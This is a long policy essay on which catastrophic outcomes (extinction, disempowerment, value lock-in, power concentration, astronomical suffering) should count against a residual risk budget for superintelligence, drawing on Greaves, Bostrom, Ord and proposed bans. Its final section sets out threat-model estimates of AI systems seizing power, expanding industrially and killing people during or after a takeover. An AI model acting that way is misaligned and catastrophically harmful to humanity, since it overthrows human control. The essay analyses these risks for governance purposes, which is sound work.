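# Which bad outcomes should count against a residual risk budget for superintelligence

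## What a residual risk budget is and why its list of outcomes matters

Residual risk is the risk that remains once people have taken all the safety measures they are going to take. The term comes from general risk management, and regulators now apply it to AI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and a residual risk budget for it is the most residual risk a society would accept and still permit someone to build it. The budget needs a number, such as 1%, and a list of the disasters that count. Without the list the number has no meaning, because accepting a 1% chance of human extinction is very different from accepting a 1% chance of any lasting harm to humanity.

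### Residual risk, budget and threshold

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before anyone acts to reduce it, from residual risk, the level afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies this distinction to the most advanced AI models. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) traces it to the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and finds a similar idea in Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act. Under that article, providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. The overall check matters because several risks that seem tolerable individually can add up to an intolerable one.

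In ordinary risk management, "risk" combines a harm's severity with its likelihood. For this kind of budget, it is simpler to define residual risk as the probability alone. Severity then affects which outcomes count and how heavily.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites numerical risk limits already used in two industries. In aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Each limit specifies an outcome, and an engineer who did not know what counted as a failure could not tell whether an aircraft met the standard. Both limits are also rates, which suit activities that continue for decades and allow the industry to learn from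 accidents. Permission to build superintelligence might be a single decision with no second attempt, so its budget would have to be a total probability.

An example with invented figures shows why the list matters. Suppose a government requires the summed risk to stay below a threshold of 1%, and a developer applies for permission. The government's assessors estimate that, with all its safety measures in place, the project has a 0.6% chance of ending in human extinction. They also estimate a 0.9% chance that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future.

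| Outcomes that count | Summed risk | Verdict at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.6% | Passes |
| Extinction and permanent disempowerment | 1.5% | Fails |

The assessors agree on every fact and probability, and the project is the same in both rows. The verdict depends entirely on which outcomes are counted outcomes, meaning outcomes whose probability counts against the budget. The government could raise the threshold to 2% when it lengthens the list, and the project would pass again. Whether it should depends on why it chose 1%.

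Published forecasts show a similar gap. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It reports that median expert forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, and that forecasts of wider catastrophes, such as permanent loss of human control, are significantly higher. The model uses a risk of 15%.

### The five candidate outcomes

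Human extinction is the easiest to picture. Everyone dies, perhaps because an AI system designs a virus that no one can stop.

Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, and possibly comfortable, but no longer in charge. AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armies, and no vote, strike or revolt can change what they do.

Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions becomes effectively impossible to change. For example, a world government could use AI to enforce its founding creed for thousands of years, whatever later generations think of it.

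Extreme concentration of power means that one person or a small group holds power that no one else can check or take away. The head of a company would have such power if its AI systems could outmatch every army and police force.

An s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, which means suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. In one scenario, owners make trillions of copies of digital minds that can feel pain and put them to work without caring whether they suffer.

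These outcomes overlap. A dictator with superintelligent enforcers could disempower everyone else and lock in a creed at the same time, and a budget that added up the probabilities of each outcome would count that future more than once. Takeover is the seizure of effectively all power, by AI systems or by a small group of people using them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes the AI version as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Takeover is best understood as an event that could bring about any of the five outcomes, rather than as a sixth. A society has reason to fear the condition a takeover would leave behind, rather than the event itself.

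### Who would use such a budget

The obvious user of a residual risk budget is a body that has to decide whether to lift a ban on superintelligence. No such body exists, but several groups have proposed bans, citing different harms.

The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists concerns including economic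 displacement and disempowerment, lost civil liberties, the erosion of dignity and human control, risks to national security, and the possible extinction of humanity.

That breadth helps a petition, since people with different worries can sign it. Among the signatories quoted in the announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites a significant chance of human extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, sees a threat to the foundations of "our common humanity", and Bengio asks for systems that cannot harm people through either misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use. But the same breadth would make it hard for a scientific panel to certify the first condition, because the panel would have to decide what superintelligence must be safe *from*, and the Statement leaves that open.

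The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, has made a more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit AI training above a set amount of computation and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would govern the coalition and could amend the agreement only by consensus. Of the bodies proposed so far, this council comes closest to one that would use a residual risk budget.

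The draft gives the council no threshold to apply. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are qualitative. They include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. These conditions would lower the risk but not eliminate it, so a council that lifted the restrictions on these grounds would be accepting some remaining risk, whether or not it stated how much.

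Scher and colleagues also name different harms in different parts of the document. In the preamble, they give one reason for the treaty, that superintelligence could lead to "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". They also define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In the accompanying argument, however, their central fear is AI that permanently disempowers humanity, with extinction as the plausible result. They place extreme concentration of power among the dangers that humanity can probably survive. But when they answer the objection that their treaty would help authoritarians, they warn that between one and ten individuals might control superintelligence, with little to prevent "permanent authoritarian lock-in". Humanity could survive such a lock-in and still never escape it, and a council that read only the preamble would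 have no instructions about it. Neither their overview of AI risks nor the Future of Life Institute's list includes astronomical suffering.

Legislators have run into the same difficulty over wording. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 both the United States and the United Kingdom had bills to ban superintelligence. The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the definition of superintelligence to any AI able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity". When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban as covering AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is "capable of destroying humanity". An AI system might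 be able to disempower humanity without being able to destroy it.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the ban as permanent, which amounts to a risk budget of zero. A respectable argument for this starts from *Acceptable Misalignment*, which maintains that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Someone who applies this strictly to superintelligence will refuse to set any budget. The drawback is that the refusal holds however good the safety measures become and whatever benefits superintelligence might bring. Anyone who can imagine lifting a ban one day, as the signatories of the Statement and Scher and colleagues can, would tolerate some remaining risk and needs to say which outcomes it is a risk of.

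### "Similarly bad outcomes"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become smarter than their supervisors. In a post written in a personal capacity and reproduced in Revkin (2026), *Are We Cooked?*, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

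Benthall (2026) replied the next day in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Benthall found the parenthesis grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad to human extinction. The reply defines risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is to that hazard. For extinction, E is at most every human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out, and it is hard to see what other outcome would put as much at stake.

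Much of the post concerns the hazard, including whether "AI" is the right name for a danger that may really lie in engineered viruses or nuclear weapons, which bears on how likely the outcomes are. Benthall also partly answers the question of which outcomes should count. Hinton had told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Benthall concedes that the similarly bad outcomes begin to appear in this scenario, because an AI that dominated humanity would threaten "a different Exposure". People would lose their standing and their control over events, but might keep their lives. It is hard to say how that loss compares with extinction.

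Marks's loose phrase does no harm in a short warning, but a licensing body could not use it. An estimate for "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" can't be compared with any threshold until somebody specifies which outcomes count as similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate is for one outcome over a stated time span, so an assessor who accepted it could compare it directly with a 1% threshold and would find it more than ten times too high.

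Filling it in takes several decisions, and their order matters. The drafters first need a test that an outcome must meet to count, because otherwise they will list whatever they happen to fear most. The usual starting point is existential catastrophe, which covers premature extinction and any permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. The drafters can then apply the test to each of the five outcomes. Those that pass may differ in how bad they are, so the drafters need weights before they can add anything up. They can sensibly set the threshold only after that, since every outcome they add either uses up part of the allowance or gives them a reason to change it. Finally, they write the rule in words definite enough that two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

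## Choosing the test an outcome must meet to count

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the definitions that drafters might borrow, and they come down to four tests.

| Test | What an event must do to count | What the test lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | End Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life prematurely | Extinction alone |
| Lost value | In fact destroy a large fraction of the future's value | Extinction, and anything that turns out nearly as bad |
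| Lost expected value | Destroy a large fraction of the value that people could expect from the future | Extinction, and anything with nearly as bad a prospect |
| Lost potential | Destroy what humanity could have become | Depends on the meaning of "potential" |

### Extinction alone

Greaves finds that the simplest test, which counts only the extinction of the human species, needs refining. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Humans might also evolve into another species, or give way to other beings that think and feel as richly as they do, and that need not be a disaster. Losing the Earth would not be the end if people were thriving on other planets. The wording in the table includes these changes but leaves some borderline cases about what counts as a successor.

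*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recommends understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of human extinction, because writers on AI switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without defining them. A clear definition would help a licensing body, whose assessors need to agree on what they are estimating. But the extinction test has a serious drawback, which is that it ignores other futures that seem similarly bad. Greaves's examples include a world under permanent totalitarian control and one in which the survivors of a nuclear war live at subsistence level and never rebuild.

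### Lost value and lost expected value

A broader test counts any outcome roughly as bad as extinction. In one version, an event counts if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

This version judges events by what actually follows, so nobody can be sure at the time whether a catastrophe has happened. A world dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse after ten years. The version would also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and one of them founded a permanent tyranny. Greaves thinks this is strange but harmless, since no one could have foreseen it and no one would spend money on preventing it.

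The other version uses expected value, the average value of all the ways the future could go, with each weighted by its probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\big)$$

Here V is the value of how the world turns out, p is the set of probabilities that the assessors' evidence supports, and E[V, p] is the expected value of V given those probabilities. $p_C$ is p adjusted by supposing that C happens, and $p_X$ is p adjusted by supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The left side is therefore the loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The cut-off α is the fraction of the loss from extinction that the loss from C must exceed. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. Greaves accepts this vagueness because the concept is itself vague, but a body that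 issues licences has to choose a number.

An invented example shows how much the choice of α matters. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100, the value after extinction is 0, and assessors give a value of 30 to a permanent global dictatorship that keeps people fed and healthy but unfree. The dictatorship destroys 70% of the value that extinction would destroy, so it counts if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. If the chance of such a dictatorship is 0.5%, it uses half of a developer's 1% budget at the lower threshold and none at the higher one. The usual short definition of existential catastrophe, which requires the loss of "most" of the future's value, amounts to the lower threshold.

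The formula's starting value already takes account of every danger the world faces, so fewer outcomes would count against a budget built on it as the world became more dangerous. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 but there is a 40% chance of extinction from other causes, so the expected value is only 60. The same dictatorship now destroys exactly half of what extinction would, and no longer exceeds the 50% cut-off. Greaves notes the extreme case, in which a bad outcome is already almost certain and so its arrival hardly lowers expected value. Drafters can avoid this problem by measuring every loss against a fixed good future.

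The assessors also have a reason to prefer judging by actual results, although Greaves leans towards expected value. Suppose the dictatorship has a 1% chance of arising and, once in place, a 40% chance of being temporary, after which the future is worth the full 100. Its expected value is 58, a loss of 42%, so under the formula with α at 50% the assessors count nothing against the budget. If they judge by results, they count the 0.6% chance that it arises and lasts. A budget already consists of probabilities, so they can add that 0.6% directly. Judging by results also keeps a serious danger in the budget when its expected loss falls just short of the cut-off.

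Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, because of an admittedly unrealistic case. In this century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, who all live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value would match that of extinction, and the episode would be an existential catastrophe under the formula alone. The permanence condition excludes it. Drafters who want to count vast suffering for its own sake therefore have reason to be cautious about requiring permanence for every outcome.

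### A catastrophe that nobody can observe

The adjusted probabilities in the formula involve a further choice, which Greaves illustrates with a case called Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else may rationally go on hoping for as long as humanity lasts.

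Now suppose that people discover the truth. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and the discovery only reveals it. Whether the formula gives this result depends on how the assessors suppose that an event happens. If they use conditioning, they treat the event as news and update their beliefs. Expected value then collapses when people discover the truth, so the discovery itself qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which the assessors ask what the event would bring about. Under this method, the takeover causes the loss and the discovery does not, because learning that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent.

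Greaves grants that someone could accept the first answer, because it would not lead anyone to put resources in the wrong place. In a budget, however, it would cause double counting, because assessors who added up the probabilities of all qualifying events would count both the takeover and its discovery.

Secret Lock-in also rules out dating a catastrophe by the moment when people's expectations collapse. The dictatorship's subjects never lose hope, and after an extinction there is nobody left to have expectations. A society could exceed its risk budget and suffer the outcome it feared without most of its members recognising it. A few quiet years after the release of a superintelligence would therefore not prove that the decision to release it had been safe. Assessors have to estimate the chance of a hidden, irreversible loss before the release.

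### Lost potential

Most writers on existential risk have defined it by lost potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. The bad outcome of an existential risk would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

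Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the wording so that the outcome is either the premature extinction of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom divides these outcomes into four classes. In the first, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which means having nearly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity but can never put it to much good use. In the fourth, a mature civilisation begins well but is later ruined.

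Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples are a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord as deliberately leaving the cut-off vague, but insisting that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. That sounds closer to a 90% loss than a 50% loss, so the dictatorship worth 30 might not qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's definition to separate the worst category of lost control over AI from cases that people could still reverse.

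Potential is hard to define. Greaves considers defining it as the value of the best future still possible, and tests this against a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition no potential is lost, even though people have lost nearly all hope of reaching that future. Ord clearly wants such cases to count. Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. But a locked-in tyranny is a catastrophe largely because no one expects humanity to act wisely under it, and this definition assumes that humanity would. Greaves concludes that the only workable definition reduces potential to expected value. If that is right, drafters lose nothing by leaving out the word "potential".

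### How the test depends on ethics

Three of the four tests require putting a value on the future, and ethical theories do this differently. They disagree most about extinction.

On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. This is one form of the impersonal view, on which people not yet born matter too. It makes extinction enormously bad because extinction prevents so many lives. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10 million billion future lives. He also quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater,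 because only the second ends human history.

A person-affecting view judges an outcome by what it does to people who exist now. Extinction by violence or disease would still be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the position of the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future lives. Bostrom points out that mature technology might let people live for an extremely long time. If people alive today could benefit from it, they would have far more to lose, which would narrow the gap between this view and one that also counts future lives.

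People with suffering-focused views, which give relieving suffering strong priority over creating happiness, may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, because an empty world contains no pain. Some people believe that humans do so much harm to other animals that an early end to humanity would be a net gain. Bostrom admitted in 2002 that the category of sudden extinction assumes that it is not worse to be alive than not to be alive.

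These disputes undermine the formula because its right-hand side is defined relative to the badness of extinction. Suppose a war kills 60% of the people now alive and the survivors rebuild within a century. On the total view, this loss might be a tiny fraction of the loss from extinction, but on a strict person-affecting view it is roughly 60% as large, so the war would count under a 50% cut-off even though humanity recovers completely.

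The formula doesn't make sense for someone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. If they score the world after extinction 20 points above the expected future, the bracket is −20 and, with α at 50%, the right-hand side is −10. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −10, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a loss of −20, does not.

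Greaves accepts that extinction works as a yardstick for other outcomes only if it is enormously bad, and leaves open what should replace it. Greaves adds that people who doubt that extinction is bad would probably still count some of the other outcomes, such as a totalitarian takeover made possible by technology. Bostrom avoids this problem by stipulating that all premature extinction counts, even where it would be relatively benign on some theories. Drafters can do the same by naming extinction separately, so that they need not prove to every citizen that it is the right yardstick for other outcomes.

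### The "Democratising Risk" objection

In a paper first posted in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value or potential. They argue that these definitions rest on a particular view of the good future, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the beliefs that humans should explore enhanced or "posthuman" forms of life, that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, and that people today should often base their decisions on the far future. They think few people hold all three beliefs, and that a field that speaks for humanity should not take them for granted.

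Their best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme classes this as permanent stagnation, which makes it an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. If humanity could not reach technological maturity without superintelligence, anyone applying this definition would have to count a permanent ban as an existential catastrophe too, however content people were.

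Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's more abstract wording. Ord proposes that humanity first bring existential risk down to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. They argue that nobody can identify threats to a potential that nobody has yet defined. They also consider the definitions too vague for a repeatable risk assessment, since they do not specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari raises a related problem. If humanity's potential is the set of all futures open to it, that set includes centuries of genocide and war, and losing those futures is no tragedy. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures, or only humanity's positive potential. Either change would fix this, but someone would then have to decide which futures are good.

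Bostrom had already answered part of this. In his view, people can have many reasons to prevent existential catastrophe without being utilitarians, such as loyalty to a shared human project or a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. Almost everyone would also agree that a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology unused, had failed dismally. And he thinks people have reason to avoid an outcome they are sure would not be good, even if they are unsure whether it would be bad. These replies succeed for extinction and misery, but they are much weaker for a contented society that stops inventing things, because many people would call that future good.

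Cremer's post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk* drew further replies on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some readers thought the paper covered too much ground and asserted more than it argued. Cremer answered that its purpose was to expose assumptions rather than to refute the approach. Another commenter objected to the paper's remark that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. The commenter thought 48.6% of children would die young in such a future, and found that abhorrent. This is a strong objection to a return to pre-industrial life, but it does not apply to a society that keeps modern medicine and merely stops advancing. Adam Gleave, who disagreed with parts of the paper, accepted that defining risk by technological maturity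 makes technological development look largely inevitable. Gleave added that a society could reach maturity without many particular technologies, or at least delay them for a very long time.

The objection shows that "potential" can't serve as a neutral word in a public rule, but not that the techno-utopian picture is false. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that an unpopular view may be correct. Descriptive wording doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Bostrom defines permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, yet that class contains the most disputed judgement.

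### A plain list, agreed politically

A government could drop the general test from its rule and list the outcomes that count instead. Greaves describes producing such a list by starting from a definition that uses value words, then replacing those words with descriptions of the cases one believes the definition covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly separates the disappearance of all living humans, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of people's influence together with any means of restoring it. Each is a condition the world could end up in, and the third need not begin with a sudden disaster. A list of conditions would therefore include slow catastrophes that a list of dramatic events would miss.

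Cremer and Kemp suggest beginning with dystopias that most theories of value reject, which is easier than agreeing on an ideal future. They also suggest putting proposals for reducing risk to assemblies of ordinary citizens. There is some precedent for choosing values because people share them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* observes that risk policy usually measures harm by human lives lost because people value human life more widely and more strongly than most other things. Another advantage of an agreed list is that people can support it for different reasons. One citizen might vote to include extinction for the sake of future generations, and another for the sake of people alive today.

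A list that people agree on can still be bad. *Technocracy vs populism* argues that giving the public more say makes decisions worse on average. A commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. The same problem would arise for digital minds, which might suffer in enormous numbers and would have no vote. A list also covers only the disasters its drafters have thought of.

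It is sensible to use a general test to draw up the list but leave it out of the rule. Experts could propose any outcome that would permanently destroy more than half the value of a good future, and show whether it meets that test under total, person-affecting and suffering-focused views. They would propose astronomical suffering separately, because the permanence condition could otherwise exclude it. A political body would then decide which proposals to accept, and could add to the list as new dangers came to light. The assessors would receive only plain descriptions of the listed outcomes, so they could estimate probabilities without first settling population ethics.

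## Counting only human extinction

The shortest list of bad outcomes a government could adopt contains only human extinction. No other harm that superintelligence did to people would count against the budget.

### The case for a single entry

People who disagree about most other questions in AI agree that it should not kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts, and so did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose companies were building the most advanced systems. Those three executives would probably have been less willing to sign a statement about extreme concentration of power.

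Extinction is also easier to define than the alternatives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The institute wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's, but its staff could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. They settled for extinction or a collapse in population or output lasting a million years. Disasters that kill many people but not everyone have no natural boundary either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Ćirković proposed a threshold for global catastrophe of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many.

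A risk budget that counts only human extinction is hard to abuse. Suppose two rival governments sit on the council that grants permission. Either could describe the other's project as value lock-in or a dangerous concentration of power and find experts to agree, because almost any decisive lead in AI looks like such a concentration. It would have more trouble arguing that the rival was about to kill everyone, including the rival's own citizens. It could still exaggerate the probability of extinction, but the council would then be debating evidence rather than definitions.

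Counting only extinction also keeps the arithmetic simple, because assessors have no overlaps to remove and no weights to choose. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, which lets him point out that lowering the probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody can do the same calculation for "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, because people define it differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some use it for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

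### Where extinction begins and ends

Drafters who count only extinction still have to settle borderline cases. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt uses a working definition of extinction in which literally every human is dead within 300 years of an AI takeover and because of it. He excludes cases where people make an informed decision to end the species or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans.

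"Literally every human" is a strict standard. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a slight wish to preserve people might keep some of them in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans. If the shelter held a thousand people, humanity would not be extinct under this definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar summarised with the institute, used a more practical limit, defining extinction as a population below 5,000. A public rule would do better with that limit, because a government that counted only extinction would surely want a future in which only a thousand captives survived to count against a developer's risk budget.

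The time limit matters because an AI could end humanity slowly. It might let everyone live out a natural life but prevent any more births, so the last person would die about a century later. An estimate that covers only the next ten years, such as Hubinger's, leaves this out. A limit of 300 years is arbitrary, but it is long enough to include such cases and short enough that assessors can still link the deaths to a decision made today.

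Greenblatt was asking what happens after an AI takeover, so the definition requires one. But extinction could also happen without any AI seizing power, for example if terrorists used an obedient superintelligence to design a virus that killed everyone. A licensing body's rule should therefore cover any extinction that happens because someone built superintelligence, whether or not an AI takes over.

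Uploading means scanning a person's brain and running it as a computer program. Greenblatt counts people as alive if they agreed to this, or would be content with it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. Greenblatt also counts as dead anyone whom an AI rewires into a radically different person without informed consent. These rules are sensible for a forecaster, but they would cause a licensing body two difficulties. Many citizens would say that an upload is a copy and that the original person has died, and no experiment could prove them wrong. Consent is also weak evidence when it is given to a superintelligence that could talk people into almost anything. Drafters could exempt uploading only for people who chose it while they still had the power to refuse.

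Voluntary decline is an easier case. Suppose people in a rich and peaceful world have one child per couple, so each generation is half the size of the one before. With 30-year generations, a population of eight billion would fall to about eight million after 300 years and below 5,000 after roughly 600. The time limit already excludes this case, as does the exemption for informed choice, provided the choice is real. If AI systems had deliberately made parenthood unbearable or companionship with machines irresistible, the drafters would have reason to call the result a killing, but no assessor could estimate its probability with much confidence.

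The definitions differ on whether to count a case in which sentient AIs kill and replace humanity. The wording Greaves developed counts an extinction only if intelligent, sentient life from Earth has ended, so it would exclude this case. Greenblatt counts the human deaths regardless of what replaces them. This is better for a public rule because nobody knows how to test whether an AI is sentient, and the people killed would not have agreed to be replaced. Someone who thinks happy successors would make the loss smaller can argue for giving this outcome a lower weight.

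| Case | Greenblatt's definition | Sensible rule for a budget |
|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone except a thousand captives | Not extinction | Counts, because fewer than 5,000 survive |
| An AI prevents all further births | Extinction | Counts |
| A human-made virus, designed with superintelligence, kills everyone | Not extinction, because there is no takeover | Counts |
| An AI uploads everyone against their will | Extinction | Counts |
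| People freely choose to become uploads | Not extinction | Does not count |
| Small families shrink humanity over 600 years | Not extinction | Does not count |
| Sentient AIs kill everyone and then flourish | Extinction | Counts |

### How often a takeover would kill everyone

The main weakness of counting only extinction is that it leaves out cases where an AI permanently seizes all power but some people survive. How much this matters depends on how likely a takeover is to end in extinction. Greenblatt puts that likelihood at about 25%, and expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people on average. He calls these rough guesses on a very speculative topic, but he sets out the steps behind them, so a critic can see where to disagree.

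The largest danger is industrial expansion. AIs with complete power would probably build factories and power plants on a vast scale, and could wreck the climate or take the Earth apart for materials. Unless they had some motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough.

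Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least that slight motive. They might care a little about people, or expect a reward from someone who did, such as aliens they met later. The essay also considers acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. There is then a 20% chance that a slight motive would fail to save people. The AIs might be in a great hurry, several of them might be racing one another with none able to slow down, or an AI might simply never get round to such a small priority. The calculation so far is

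$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.68$$

or about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion because of a slight motive. A 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal more than slightly improves the odds a little, as does the possibility that they do not want to expand quickly. The result is about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

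AIs might also want to kill people, or to alter them in ways that amount to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, which could leave an AI with strange preferences about them. Someone might harm people to carry out a threat. Greenblatt finds such motives unlikely and adds a 4% chance of extinction from them.

The takeover itself could also kill people. Mass killing might make it easier for an AI to seize or keep power, especially if it was only slightly stronger than its opponents, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. If expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. The three routes to extinction add up to about 23%, which the essay rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die, which brings expected deaths to around half of humanity.

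Several people think this is too optimistic. One reader of Greenblatt's essay accepted the argument's structure but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even slightly, mainly because developers who managed to instil real concern for humans would probably have aligned the AIs well enough to avoid a takeover. Replacing the 85% with this figure lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from about 70% to about 10%. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky state their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For anyone who shares that view, adding other outcomes to the list hardly changes the risk from AI takeover, because they expect any takeover to cause extinction.

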